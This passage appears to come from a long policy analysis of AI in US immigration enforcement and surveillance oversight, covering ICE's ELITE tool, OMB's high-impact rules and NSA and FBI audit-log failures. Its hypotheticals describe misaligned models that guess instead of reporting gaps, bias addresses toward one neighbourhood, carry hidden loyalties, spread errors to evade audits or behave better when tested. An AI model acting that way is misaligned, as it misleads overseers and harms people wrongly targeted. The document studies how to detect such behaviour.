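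Feng and Stanley argue that the inventory appears to understate ELITE significantly, since the user guide describes a tool for finding and ranking targets, not just for tidying addresses. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an AI inventory covers only the parts of a product that use AI, and ordinary code can draw a map, filter a table and score an address by its age. On that reading, DHS described the model accurately, but anyone who took the entry as a description of all of ELITE would badly underestimate the tool. DHS first presumed the tool was high-impact, then decided it was not, based on the narrower description.

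It is safer if a language model doesn't choose targets, but a model used only for clerical tasks can still influence where officers go, because the address it extracts determines where a person's pin appears on the map.

### Tips from the public

ICE began using another language model on May 2, 2025, five weeks before the one in ELITE. This model processes tips that people submit online and runs in a separate Palantir system called Case Management & Analytics. According to DHS, analysts see the model's summary of each tip, in a field called BLUF ("bottom line up front"), before they read the details. The inventory again describes the models only as commercially available.

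The fixed list of categories keeps the model from inventing its own, but a tip can still end up in the wrong category, where it looks like every other tip.

Summaries of tips in other languages are harder to check. An analyst can click a button to translate the tipster's full account into English and compare it with the summary, but an analyst who doesn't read the original language is then comparing two machine-generated texts. DHS's entry doesn't specify whether the same model produces both. If it does, the same phrase could be wrong in both texts, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the error. A colleague who reads the original language would be a better check, and so would even a different company's translation software.

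Summarising tips by machine may continue an older practice. Feng and Stanley cite *Wired*'s suggestion that the summarising tool is an upgrade to one within FALCON, a Palantir system that ICE has used since 2012. No published account shows tips going straight into ELITE. But ELITE connects to platforms that hold case data, so a tip that leads ICE to open a case could reach ELITE's map indirectly.

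### What remains unknown

Neither inventory entry names a model or its developer. "Commercially available" could mean anything from a small, cheap model to the most capable one on sale, and these differ greatly in how well they read bad scans and how they handle ambiguous documents. Without the name and version, an outside researcher cannot run the same model on sample warrants to check for bias.

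DHS has published no accuracy figure either, and ELITE would need at least two. One would measure how often the model correctly copies the address from a document. The other would measure how often the person lives at that address, which also depends on the document's age. If DHS publishes a single figure for "address accuracy", readers will need to know which of these it measures.

It is also uncertain which contract ELITE was first developed under. The guide doesn't name ELITE's maker, but 404 Media linked it to Palantir by finding the tool's full title in a $29.9 million addendum to a Palantir contract. The addendum took effect in September 2025 and calls for the company to "continue configuration and engineering services" for ELITE and other tools. The word "continue" implies that the work had started under an earlier agreement. That could plausibly be the April purchase, because ELITE's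 AI went live less than eight weeks after the ImmigrationOS work began, and Biometric Update links payments of this size to ImmigrationOS. But Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues consider the relationship between ELITE, ImmigrationOS and ICM unresolved.

One would expect a contract to include any required level of accuracy, any duty to test a new model before it goes live, and the terms on which ICE can see the vendor's logs. 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE* reported that the advocacy group Just Futures Law has sued ICE and DHS to obtain the Palantir contracts, training material and internal communications. Those documents could settle several of these points.

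### A thousand wrong addresses

The pattern of a model's mistakes can matter more than their number. Suppose a model extracts 100,000 addresses and gets 99% of them right, leaving 1,000 errors. Suppose also that the addresses cover 2,000 neighbourhoods of similar size, so each has about 50 pins on the map.

If the errors are random, they scatter, with an average of one false pin for every two neighbourhoods. Only three or four neighbourhoods in the region would have as many as four, and nobody would notice so few among 50 pins. Each error could still be terrible for the family that answers the door, but the map would be roughly right overall.

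Now suppose that many warrants leave out the town. Like the misaligned model in the Alder Street story, this model learned in training to answer anyway instead of reporting that the town was missing. When several towns have a street of the same name, it tends to choose the one in the Eastgate neighbourhood. This accounts for 200 of its errors, and the other 800 are random.

| | Scattered errors | Errors that favour Eastgate |
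|---|---|---|
| Addresses extracted | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong addresses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overall accuracy | 99% | 99% |
| False pins in Eastgate | probably 0 or 1 | about 200 |
| All pins in Eastgate | about 50 | about 250 |

Eastgate now looks five times as dense as anywhere else, and officers act on density. JB testified that they prefer an area with many people to a single pin with a 10 percent chance of being right. That is sensible if the pins are independent, because 250 doubtful addresses will usually include many good ones, but not if most of the pins share one mistake.

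As at Alder Street, an officer looking at one case cannot see this, because the dossier would look the same if the error were a random slip. The two situations differ in how the errors are distributed across thousands of dossiers.

Checking more cases helps less than one might expect. Suppose an officer compares 20 randomly chosen leads with the original warrants every week. In both versions, the officer finds a wrong address about once every five weeks. In the biased version, one in five of those errors is in Eastgate, so the officer finds an Eastgate error about every 25 weeks. Finding two would take about a year, and two wrong addresses in the same neighbourhood about six months apart hardly look like a pattern.

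The team that goes to Eastgate is better placed to notice a problem, and might well do so, since four out of five of its leads are false. But officers already expect some people to have moved, and they may not be able to tell whether someone left in March or never lived at the address. They may not check the addresses at all. Biometric Update argues that ELITE suits an approach in which agents wait in public places in a promising area instead of trying to prove that a particular person is inside a particular home. Agents who do this in Eastgate might arrest several people who were never on the list. The operation would then count as a success, and the false cluster would look like a good lead.

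Seeing more cases at once ought to help a supervisor approving the list, but the supervisor sees a neighbourhood full of targets, which is what ELITE is supposed to find.

Someone with access to the source documents could expose the problem quickly by sampling each neighbourhood separately. Fifty pins from Eastgate would yield about 40 errors, while 50 from an ordinary neighbourhood would yield one or none. A random sample of 1,000 addresses from the whole region would take 20 times the work and reveal much less. It would turn up about ten errors, perhaps two of them in Eastgate, and an auditor who calculated only an accuracy rate would record 99% and not investigate further.

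The Eastgate model is misaligned in a modest sense, but it isn't hiding its errors. A model trying to avoid detection could spread the same 200 errors over 40 neighbourhoods, five in each, where they would be lost in the normal variation between neighbourhoods. But without the false cluster, it would lose most of its influence over where officers go. Such coordination is also hard to imagine in an extractor that processes one document at a time and has no access to the map.

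A bias unrelated to location is a more realistic worry. DHS lists no demographic variables for ELITE, but a model could read the names on the warrants. If it guessed more often when a surname was rare in its training data, the false pins could fall mostly on one ethnic group while being spread evenly across the region. The map would look normal, and sampling by neighbourhood would miss the bias. To find it, an auditor would have to think of grouping the errors by surname.

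## How agencies decide which AI systems need safeguards

The main rule on AI testing for US federal agencies comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. It requires testing and monitoring only for AI uses that an agency labels high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. The agency's choice of label therefore largely determines whether anyone has to look for faults, for example by grouping a model's errors by surname or neighbourhood, although a manager can also require such checks.

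### How the rule works

The rule is OMB's April 2025 memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, usually called M-25-21. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum that used a similar test. M-25-21 was still in force in August 2026, when the government's personnel office, OPM, explained how to apply it to recruitment in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. OMB does not appear to have replaced it since.

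An agency first checks whether a use of AI falls into one of 15 categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact. The law enforcement category includes risk assessments of individuals, face recognition, and location tracking. Another category covers risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter or stay in the country.

The agency then asks whether the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action. If an official concludes that it doesn't, they notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the extra requirements don't apply. The chief AI officer can reverse that conclusion at any time and must show it to OMB on request. The agency must also publish a summary of its reasons, but it doesn't need outside approval.

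If the label stays, the agency has seven duties:

- test the AI before deploying it
- write an impact assessment, have someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI review it, and get a signature from the official who accepts the risk
- monitor for harm, and for changes in the system or its data
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm
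- give affected people a timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal
- collect feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document all this, and they had to stop using any high-impact AI that did not meet the requirements. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, and pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt.

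Some domestic surveillance falls outside these duties because OMB exempts intelligence agencies. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* notes that the exemption covers DHS's own Office of Intelligence and Analysis, whose focus is explicitly domestic and which may be using AI to analyse Americans' social media posts.

### How DHS applied it

DHS published its 2025 AI inventory on January 28, 2026. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 active uses that DHS labelled high-impact, 108 that it labelled not high-impact, and 46 that it had presumed high-impact but determined were not. Of the 97 active uses that were labelled or initially presumed high-impact, DHS therefore determined that nearly half were not. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) counted all 238 entries, including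 inactive ones, and found 55, 134 and 49 in the same three groups.

OMB's categories are broad and include some tools that do minor jobs, so a high rate of exemption doesn't prove that DHS misapplied the rule. But DHS has read the test narrowly under two administrations. According to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, the department initially classed 33 percent of its AI uses as affecting safety or rights in 2024, then cut the share to about 20 percent after downgrading several immigration tools.

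Under this reading, according to Just Security, a border system that detects people and distinguishes them from animals and vehicles did not receive the label because an agent reviews its output, even though its whole purpose is to start the process of finding and detaining people. Just Security argues that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor in a decision, not the main one. Neither OMB nor DHS had publicly explained the phrase when the article appeared in early 2025, and OMB kept it in M-25-21 without specifying how important a factor has to be.

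An agency can also leave an AI use out of the inventory. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that the DHS inspector general had found 66 uses missing from earlier mandatory reporting, including ICE's face recognition.

### ELITE's exemption

ELITE is among the 46 exempted uses because, according to DHS, its outputs are "limited to normalized address data" and officers review and validate them before deciding what to do.

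The second reason carries little weight under M-25-21, which allows a high-impact finding "whether there is or is not human oversight". The first is stronger, because OMB's requirements apply only to the part of a system that relies on AI, and OMB accepts that AI can be used in a sensitive process without its output being a principal basis for the result. If the rest of ELITE is ordinary code, DHS can fairly judge the language model only on the addresses it produces.

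Critics mostly assess the tool as a whole. Varoon Mathur, a former OMB adviser on AI, told FedScoop that the classification was "jarring to see". Hendrix objects that DHS has in effect decided that a tool that helps ICE choose which neighbourhoods to raid has no significant effects. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues add that the official description conflicts with sworn testimony that officers use ELITE to find "target rich" areas. DHS could reply to all three that it classified the model and not the map.

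A narrower objection, which is harder to answer, applies when the only current address ICE has for a man is one that the model extracted from a warrant. His immigration status may justify the arrest, but the extracted address determines which house the team goes to. The address is therefore at least an important factor in the action, which would be enough to require safeguards on Just Security's reading. DHS's position is defensible if a second source usually confirms the address, but not if many leads depend on the model's reading alone. DHS has not published the proportion of leads that do.

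Because of the exemption, ELITE's inventory entry has no risk-management section, so it lists no testing, impact assessment, monitoring or appeal process. ICE may well test the model anyway, but M-25-21 doesn't require it to.

### Mobile Fortify

The high-impact label doesn't guarantee that safeguards exist when officers start using a tool. ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to check people's identities in the field. An agent photographs someone's face, fingerprints or identity document, and the app returns possible matches from government records.

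ICE began using the Mobile Fortify app on May 20, 2025. In January 2026, DHS's inventory entry for the app labelled it high-impact and listed eight safeguards, all still in progress. One was pre-deployment testing, although agents had already been using the app for eight months. The others were the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, operator training, a fail-safe, an appeal process and user feedback. Where the entry should have described potential impacts, ICE wrote that it would identify them during the assessment.

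OMB's deadline was still two months away, so ICE could argue that it was on schedule. But Hendrix cites a case documented by 404 Media in which the app had already misidentified a woman twice during an immigration raid.

The division of labour behind the app could make a misaligned model harder to correct. According to DHS, CBP owns and operates the matching models, the technology company NEC is CBP's vendor, and ICE did not train, test or evaluate the models. If a model consistently produced certain wrong matches, ICE agents would be most likely to meet the people it had misidentified, but only CBP or NEC could fix it. Monitoring and appeals are supposed to get evidence of such errors from ICE agents to CBP and NEC, but ICE had not finished setting up either process.

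Errors can also spread beyond the app. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* notes that the app's match results feed into wider vetting and risk assessment, but that the inventory does not fully map these connections. DHS classifies each use separately, so a model whose output looks minor in its own entry could matter a great deal in a system listed elsewhere.

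### The July revision

DHS published a revised inventory in July 2026, more than three months after OMB's deadline. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department had by then filled in most of the risk-management sections for its high-impact uses. Quinn Anex-Ries of the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology asked what had happened since April with tools that the rule might have required DHS to switch off.

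CBP and ICE each reclassified a tool without giving a reason and deleted the safeguard information from its entry. CBP downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers to "presumed high-impact but determined not". ICE moved a number-plate reader back to pilot status, although DHS had listed it as operational since September 2025. As a pilot, the reader might no longer need to meet the minimum requirements.

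Tom Bowman, also of the Center, told FedScoop that when DHS decides a system is lower-risk, "the file gets thinner". That makes it harder to investigate a model later, because earlier test results show how it behaved before something changed. DHS may have kept those results internally, but outsiders can no longer see that CBP reported them.

Other changes were improvements. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified its Answer Engine screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards, though it said an appeal process did not apply. DHS gave reasons for downgrading a database used in visa screening. ICE named the vendor and described the risks and mitigations for a translation tool used in immigration interviews, in an entry Bowman called "what a good disclosure looks like". The same entry showed that the tool had been running since June 2025, a year before the public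 inventory listed it as running.

ICE also retired the Hurricane Score, a model in use since February 2019 that rated from one to five how likely people outside detention were to abscond during their immigration cases. FedScoop reports no official reason. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution researcher, guessed that the score had not helped ICE as intended.

The Hurricane Score's earlier history is better evidence that classification can work. DHS had labelled the score rights-impacting under the Biden-era rule. According to Just Security, Eric Hysen, then the department's chief AI officer, found that ICE was not testing it enough for bias. Further tests found no demographic bias, and ICE agreed to keep testing. Detection should begin roughly this way, with an official who notices a gap and has the authority to get it filled. But the score was a fairly easy case, because it produced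 a single number and ICE could later learn whether a person had absconded. Tip summaries can rarely be checked against a later outcome.

### The missing privacy assessment

DHS should have published a privacy impact assessment for ELITE regardless of how it labeled the system. A separate law, the E-Government Act of 2002, requires agencies to publish one for new or substantially changed technology that handles personal information, and ELITE's inventory entry confirms that it handles such information. Loftus reported in The Intercept on September 3, 2026, that the government never published one. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former senior DHS official, said ELITE had not gone through the usual process for preventing abuse and protecting privacy. Neither DHS nor Palantir responded to The Intercept's requests for comment.

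ELITE may be part of a wider decline in privacy assessments. Direct Message News' *ICE gave 12,000 new hires access to a surveillance tool* (2026), a second-hand summary of the same reporting, cites Callahan as saying that DHS's privacy office published one assessment in the past year, compared with 228 during her three and a half years there. The earlier rate was about 65 a year.

A privacy assessment would normally set out which records a system collects, who can search them, and what someone can do about an incorrect record. Without that information, an outsider who found a suspicious pattern of addresses would struggle to tell whether it came from the model or from one of ELITE's data sources. An assessment wouldn't test the model for misalignment, though, and Just Security notes that DHS's assessments do not systematically explain the use of AI.

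Federal law on matching records between agencies might provide another check. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues explain that, in a covered "matching program", an agency must notify people and let them verify their information before it acts against them. The man in the Alder Street case could then say that he had moved, which would be evidence from outside the platform. It is unclear from the public record whether ELITE is such a programme, and there is no sign there that ICE has notified anyone. ICE would presumably resist giving advance notice to people it plans to arrest.

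### When the model or its job changes

DHS classified a use of AI, "address extraction from criminal records", rather than a particular model. Classifying by use makes sense for ordinary software, whose risks depend mostly on what officials do with it. It works less well for misalignment, because two models can do the same job with different learned preferences.

M-25-21 does anticipate change. OMB defines a "significant modification" as an update to an AI application, or to its context, that "meaningfully alters" its impact and makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. A significant change of scope or purpose counts too. What follows depends heavily on the label the tool already has:

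| Change | Tool labelled high-impact | Tool exempted, like ELITE |
|---|---|---|
| A new model does the same job | The agency must reassess if the change meaningfully alters the AI's impact | The chief AI officer may reopen the classification |
| The model takes on a wider job, such as ranking leads | The agency must reassess if the change in scope is significant | The old justification may no longer fit, but the agency has no duty to monitor for this |
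| Officials add new data | The agency must design its monitoring to detect the change | The agency has no duty to monitor |

The memorandum's closing list of deadlines requires agencies to report exemptions to OMB every year and 30 days after significant modifications. This might prompt another review of an exemption, but only after someone at the agency has decided that a modification is significant.

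That decision is difficult when the vendor replaces a model. If the new model copies addresses slightly more accurately, an official could reasonably conclude that its impact hasn't changed. But a misaligned model that performs well would also look like a routine upgrade unless the official tested it further. Under the definition, officials must judge a model's impact before they are required to do the work that would inform that judgement. The text also allows a stricter reading, in which an official could decide that the old test results are misleading because they describe a different model, and order a full reassessment.

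The public inventory would probably not reveal that ELITE's model had been replaced, because ELITE's entry names no model and could stay the same after a switch. An expansion of the model's role is more likely to appear. The *Glossary* to an online version of the inventory distinguishes generative AI, ELITE's current type, from "agentic AI", so if ICE let the model choose its own searches, the next annual inventory should record the change.

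ICE could add new data to ELITE, such as the voter records it planned to include, without a review under either set of rules. Voter files already list addresses in columns, so the language model may never process them. In that case the model's function would stay the same, and DHS would have no reason under M-25-21 to reconsider the exemption, even though officers could search records on many more people. The privacy assessment should cover such an expansion, but nobody has published one for ELITE.

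### What ordinary testing could reveal

Even an agency that ran the full set of tests under M-25-21 would mostly be looking for ordinary faults. OMB's list of risk sources includes inaccurate, unreliable, discriminatory and misleading outputs, as well as outsiders who manipulate a model. The mention of misleading outputs could cover the effects of misalignment, but the list doesn't mention a model that pursues an aim nobody gave it. OMB does recognise that harm can occur when an AI "silently declines to take an action", as a model would if it left an urgent detail out of a tip.

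When an agency has no access to a model's code or data, OMB lets it test the model by sending it questions and examining the answers, or by giving test data to the vendor and receiving the results. For ELITE, ICE could take a few thousand warrants, have staff record the correct addresses, and compare them with ELITE's. This would reveal a model that often misreads handwriting or that broke after an update. Sorting the errors by surname and town could also expose a consistent bias like the Eastgate one.

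Rare misbehaviour is much harder to catch. If a model goes wrong on a fraction *p* of documents, the chance that a random sample of *n* documents contains at least one such case is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose a model alters addresses only for people connected with one organisation, who appear in one document in 10,000. A test of 1,000 documents has about a 10 percent chance of including even one such document, and the tester would then see a single wrong address, which looks like an ordinary mistake. The agency would need to test about 30,000 documents to raise that chance to 95 percent. Lamerton and Roger found that outside testing mostly missed narrow hidden loyalties, which is consistent with this arithmetic. Those loyalties were visible in the training data, which M-25-21 does not require agencies to inspect.

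A capable model might also behave better when it recognises a test, and it could easily tell old warrants with invented names and clean scans from live ones. OMB encourages agencies to test purchased AI in real-world conditions and to make sure developers haven't trained on the test data. Both steps would help, but they are procurement advice, and OMB asks for them only "where practicable".

The Alder Street model could pass an ordinary accuracy test without hiding anything. People who build test sets tend to drop documents when they can't agree on the right answer, and on those documents this model tends to guess confidently instead of answering "unclear". ICE could find the problem with little effort by keeping a few hundred of them in the test and counting how often the model answers "unclear".

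## Query logs and audits

Testing before deployment can miss rare misbehaviour, so an agency also needs to check what a system does in live use. The usual method is to keep an audit log of every search and have someone review a sample. American intelligence agencies have worked under such rules for about twenty years, and court records describe two failures in unusual detail, one at the National Security Agency (NSA) and one at the FBI. In both, software searched records in ways its overseers did not know about. Neither case involved a misaligned model, but the overseers of such a model could be in much the same position.

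### The NSA's alert list

In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a federal court that meets in secret to supervise intelligence gathering, let the NSA begin collecting call records in bulk. A record showed which numbers had been in contact, when, and for how long, but not what anyone said. Because nearly all the records concerned people whom nobody was investigating, the court allowed analysts to search for a phone number or similar identifier only if they had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was linked to particular terrorist organisations.

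The NSA already had an alert list that helped analysts decide what to look at first. Every day, software compared incoming call records with the identifiers on the list and notified counterterrorism staff of any match. Analysts could investigate a match further only if the identifier met the court's standard. But the daily comparison was itself a search of the records, and it used the whole list. On January 15, 2009, 1,935 of the 17,835 identifiers on the list, or about 11 percent, met the standard. The software was also searching the records for the other 15,900, which the court had prohibited.

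The court had tried to guard against this by requiring every application to renew the programme to include a compliance report. In the first report, in August 2006, the NSA said that the list held 3,980 numbers. It said that every foreign number met the standard and that every domestic one was either approved by the court or in direct contact with a foreign number that met it. This claim about the standard was wrong, and the NSA repeated it in similar words in every later report up to December 2008.

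A managing lawyer at the NSA had drafted the description and asked colleagues to check that everything in it was true. Those who knew the programme did not correct the description. The NSA later explained that its lawyers and intelligence staff had understood the report's terms differently without realising it. Some staff believed that the court's limits covered only "archived" data, not records that had just arrived. The court said this reading "strains credulity", because it would let the NSA escape the rule by choosing when to archive. The NSA also admitted that no one person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

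According to the government's February 2009 memorandum to the court, the fault came to light when Justice Department lawyers discussed the alert list with NSA staff at a briefing on January 9. The government notified the court on January 15, and the NSA shut the list down on January 24. By then, the prohibited searches had gone on for more than two and a half years.

### Searches nobody knew they were making

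NSA analysts also broke the rule in manual searches. In April 2008, 31 of them unknowingly searched the call records over five days, using 2,373 foreign identifiers that nobody had checked against the standard. The NSA suspended their access, retrained them, and changed the search tool so that analysts had to switch on access to these records deliberately. One analyst failed to install the new version and searched with five more unapproved identifiers. Two others used 280 unapproved identifiers between December 2008 and January 2009, after the new software and training were in place.

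When one search box covers several sources, a person can easily search a database without knowing it, because they have little reason to think about which source an answer came from. An analytics platform joins many more sources than the NSA's analysts were using.

After the alert list became known, the NSA's director ordered a review to trace the call records through the whole system. On February 18 the reviewers found a second automated tool that had been searching with unapproved identifiers since May 2006. According to the court, the NSA discovered it only because of the review.

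In its order of March 2, 2009, the court concluded that its rules had been "so frequently and systemically violated" that they had never worked effectively. It let the NSA keep collecting records because the government had repeatedly described the programme as vital, but it barred analysts from searching them without case-by-case approval, except to prevent an imminent threat to life. The government had to report any such emergency search by 5 p.m. on the next business day.

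The government had argued that new technical safeguards made further action unnecessary. The court disagreed, partly because a filter meant to stop the NSA from collecting too much in another case had failed. The filter had not worked since the site using it opened in July 2008, and the NSA discovered this only the following January. The court therefore required a sworn statement that the NSA had tested each technical fix and shown that it worked.

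The review took until the summer. The Department of Justice's *Report of the United States* (2009) describes several further violations, including a database that let analysts at the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center read search results before the NSA had removed protected information about Americans. Stopping the alert list did not affect results that other agencies had already received. The report attributes the violations to the system's complexity and the lack of a shared understanding among the people responsible for it, rather than to a single cause. It also notes that a number of the safeguards had operated properly.

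This history applies only partly to misaligned models. The alert list was a simple matching program, so once someone asked the right question, the NSA could count exactly how many identifiers broke the rule. A model that has learned to favour certain answers contains no such list. But oversight of a model would have the same weakness if everyone depended on a written description of the software. The court read reports by lawyers, the lawyers depended on technical staff, and no one on the technical staff knew the entire system. A language model with permission to run its own searches would add more actions that somebody has to describe correctly.

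### The FBI's filtering tools

The second failure happened under a newer law with stricter logging rules. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies compel American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. When an American writes to a target, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI can search the collection for Americans' messages without a warrant.

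In April 2024 Congress required FBI agents to record a reason for each search of this kind and to get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and it required the Justice Department to audit the searches. Four months later, the department's overseers learned that the FBI was running a "filtering" tool outside these rules. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from an advocacy group that favours a warrant requirement, reports that the FBI did not count or track searches made with the tool, record reasons for them, or get the required approvals, and that nobody audited them.

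*Senators* (2026), a summary of reporting by the magazine WIRED, describes a tool that let agents pick out people who had been in contact with a surveillance target and read their messages. Typing an American's name into the ordinary search box would create a log entry, but an agent could apparently read much the same material without creating one by opening a target's messages and filtering them for that American.

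In February 2025, the Justice Department told the surveillance court about the uncounted searches, roughly six months after its overseers had learned of the tool. The government switched the tool off early that year, and the FBI later turned on a rebuilt version.

In March 2026 the court issued another opinion, which is still classified. Press reports cited by the Brennan Center describe a second, similar FBI tool that avoided the 2024 requirements, this time seemingly with the Justice Department's approval. They also describe comparable tools at the NSA and CIA. According to *Senators*, the court decided that narrowing the data to an American's messages counts as a search of that American, and it ordered the agencies to rebuild the tools. The Justice Department is appealing parts of the ruling.

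That appeal suggests that the agencies' disagreement with the court is at least partly sincere. Someone who filters a page of results may not think of it as a new search, just as some NSA staff thought that newly collected records were not yet "archived". In both cases, what the log left out depended on how the agency understood a word. Language models will raise the same problem more often. If an officer asks a model to summarise a family's case and the model reads the files of four relatives, the log could show one search or five, depending on how its designers defined a search.

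The missing searches also make the FBI's published totals hard to interpret. The FBI counted 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Stricter rules may account for much of the 95 percent fall from 2022 to 2024. But the Brennan Center points out that the 2024 total omits searches made with the filtering tool, and that the true number is probably unknowable because the FBI kept no count of them. It considers the 2025 totals incomplete as well.

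### The unpublished ruling

The March 2026 opinion would show outsiders how the tools' queries went unlogged, but the government has not released it. Baratta (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the law gives the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to review and publish a significant court opinion. That period ended on September 13.

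In April, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Mark Warner, had asked for the opinion much sooner, within 15 days, so that it could inform the debate on renewing Section 702. The American Prospect notes that Cotton nevertheless objected when the Senate tried to pass a short extension of the law that included a provision on declassification. In July, Todd Blanche, now attorney general, replied "Yes" when senators asked in writing whether he would declassify the opinion by the deadline.

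In October, Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff accused the administration of breaking the law and gave it until November 6 to explain the delay in releasing the court order. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, makes the same accusation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued for the order on November 24. Rijo (2026), in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*, reports that the intelligence director's office agreed in mid-October to handle EPIC's request quickly, then did not answer two follow-up emails. On December 4, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* still described the order as unpublished.

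The government has given little public explanation for the delay. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said before his confirmation that officials were "working arduously" to declassify the opinion. Publishing a description of search tools could help foreign targets avoid them, and some members of Congress can read the classified opinion. Senator Dick Durbin, who has read it, told colleagues that it would change their view of the programme. But inspectors at other agencies have not seen the opinion, so they cannot use it to look for the same gap in their own logs.

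Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but the court had approved another year of collection on March 17. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, explains that existing orders allow collection to continue until March 17, 2027. Some members of both parties want to renew the law before the new Congress takes office. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. In mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to do this, or whether to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages.

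A warrant requirement would bring in a judge before a search, which could prevent some misuse. It would not reveal a tool that runs searches nobody recognises as searches, because nobody would think to request a warrant for them.

### What a compliance rate counts

Supporters of the current system can point to frequent audits and high compliance rates. In April 2026, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, described weekly audits. Fact sheets published by the intelligence agencies in March 2026 gave a 98.9 percent compliance rate for the FBI's searches for Americans. The Justice Department's inspector general had found a similar rate, 98.6 percent, in October 2025.

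These figures are evidence that agents now follow the rules when they use the ordinary search box, but they are incomplete. As *Senators* notes, the fact sheets do not mention the court's findings about filtering tools, and the inspector general could not conclude that the FBI's problems with searches were "entirely in the past".

Suppose an agency logs 10,000 searches and 98.9 percent of them follow the rules, which leaves 110 violations. Suppose an unlogged tool runs another 10,000 searches, half of which break the rules. The true compliance rate is then

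(9,890 + 5,000) / 20,000 = 74.5 percent (rounded)

but an audit of the log would still report 98.9 percent, and auditing every week instead of every year would not change this.

Even a complete count of improper searches would not show whether a model was misaligned. A search complies if an authorised person had a proper reason for it and followed the procedure. An officer could follow every rule when looking someone up and still receive an address that a misaligned model had chosen badly, and the audit would record the search as compliant.

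### Logs that exposed misuse

Logs do sometimes work, as a case involving Flock Safety's number-plate cameras shows. Officers normally enter a reason when they search the network, and the system keeps it. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that a sheriff's officer in Texas had searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman and had entered as the reason that she had had an abortion. The sheriff said that her family was worried about her safety. Whatever the motive, the public learned of the search because the log recorded the officer's reason and reporters obtained the log.

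A case in Sedgwick, Kansas, shows the value and limits of query logs. The Wichita Eagle reported in 2024 that the town's police chief had used Flock cameras to track a former girlfriend and her new partner more than 200 times. The log entries later served as evidence against him, but he had given false reasons, such as a missing child, and he continued searching for months. A reviewer who read only one entry would have seen an apparently legitimate search. The repetition revealed the misuse, because few honest investigations require searching for the same two people that often.

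These logs exposed people who had typed a search themselves. Flock, which cannot detect abuse by its users, did not uncover either case. Detection in both cases depended on the reason field, which would be a weaker check on a language model. A model that runs searches for an officer could fill in the field itself and would probably write a fluent, relevant reason every time. The useful evidence would then be the pattern of searches, as it was in Sedgwick.

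### Palantir's controls and their limits

Palantir makes a reasonable case that its software is easier to audit than the systems it replaces. Administrators can restrict individual records to particular users, and the platform logs what those users open, change or export. Agencies can also require users to justify sensitive actions beforehand. An old database with a shared password or a spreadsheet emailed between colleagues has none of these controls.

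Some of Palantir's newer tools let administrators trace an automated workflow step by step, including its calls to a language model. This partly fixes the problem of logs that hold only an analyst's original question. With such a trace, an auditor could see that a model had read four relatives' files to write one summary. The trace wouldn't show why the model left something out of the summary, though comparing many traces might reveal a pattern.

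All of this depends on how the customer sets up the software and whether anyone reads the results. Access controls can only enforce an agency's own decisions about who gets access. Loftus reported in September 2026 that ICE had given new hires access to ELITE before it finished vetting them. Direct Message News put their number at 12,000. ELITE's logs may have recorded everything these recruits did, but the logs are harder to interpret with thousands of new users, because a reviewer has no earlier behaviour to compare theirs with. New hires are also less likely than experienced officers to recognise a strange result from the model.

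A system can reach users before its logging works at all, as happened in one military project. In September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official, wrote a memo that rated an early version of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) "very high risk". NGC2 is a battlefield data system that the defence company Anduril was developing with Palantir and other firms. According to Reuters, which reported on the memo that October, the Army could not control what users saw or observe what they did. Any authorised user could open all the applications and data, whatever their clearance, and the system did not log it.

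Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot of the project, and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Army officials said that the memo had helped them identify problems and that they had since dealt with them. NGC2 is not a surveillance platform, and a prototype will have gaps that a finished product shouldn't. The episode suggests that such faults can be corrected, since an Army official examined the system, wrote down what was missing and got a response within weeks. But this fault was unusually easy to find, because the absence of a log is much more noticeable than the omission of a single tool from one, as happened at the FBI.

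### How many outputs an auditor has to read

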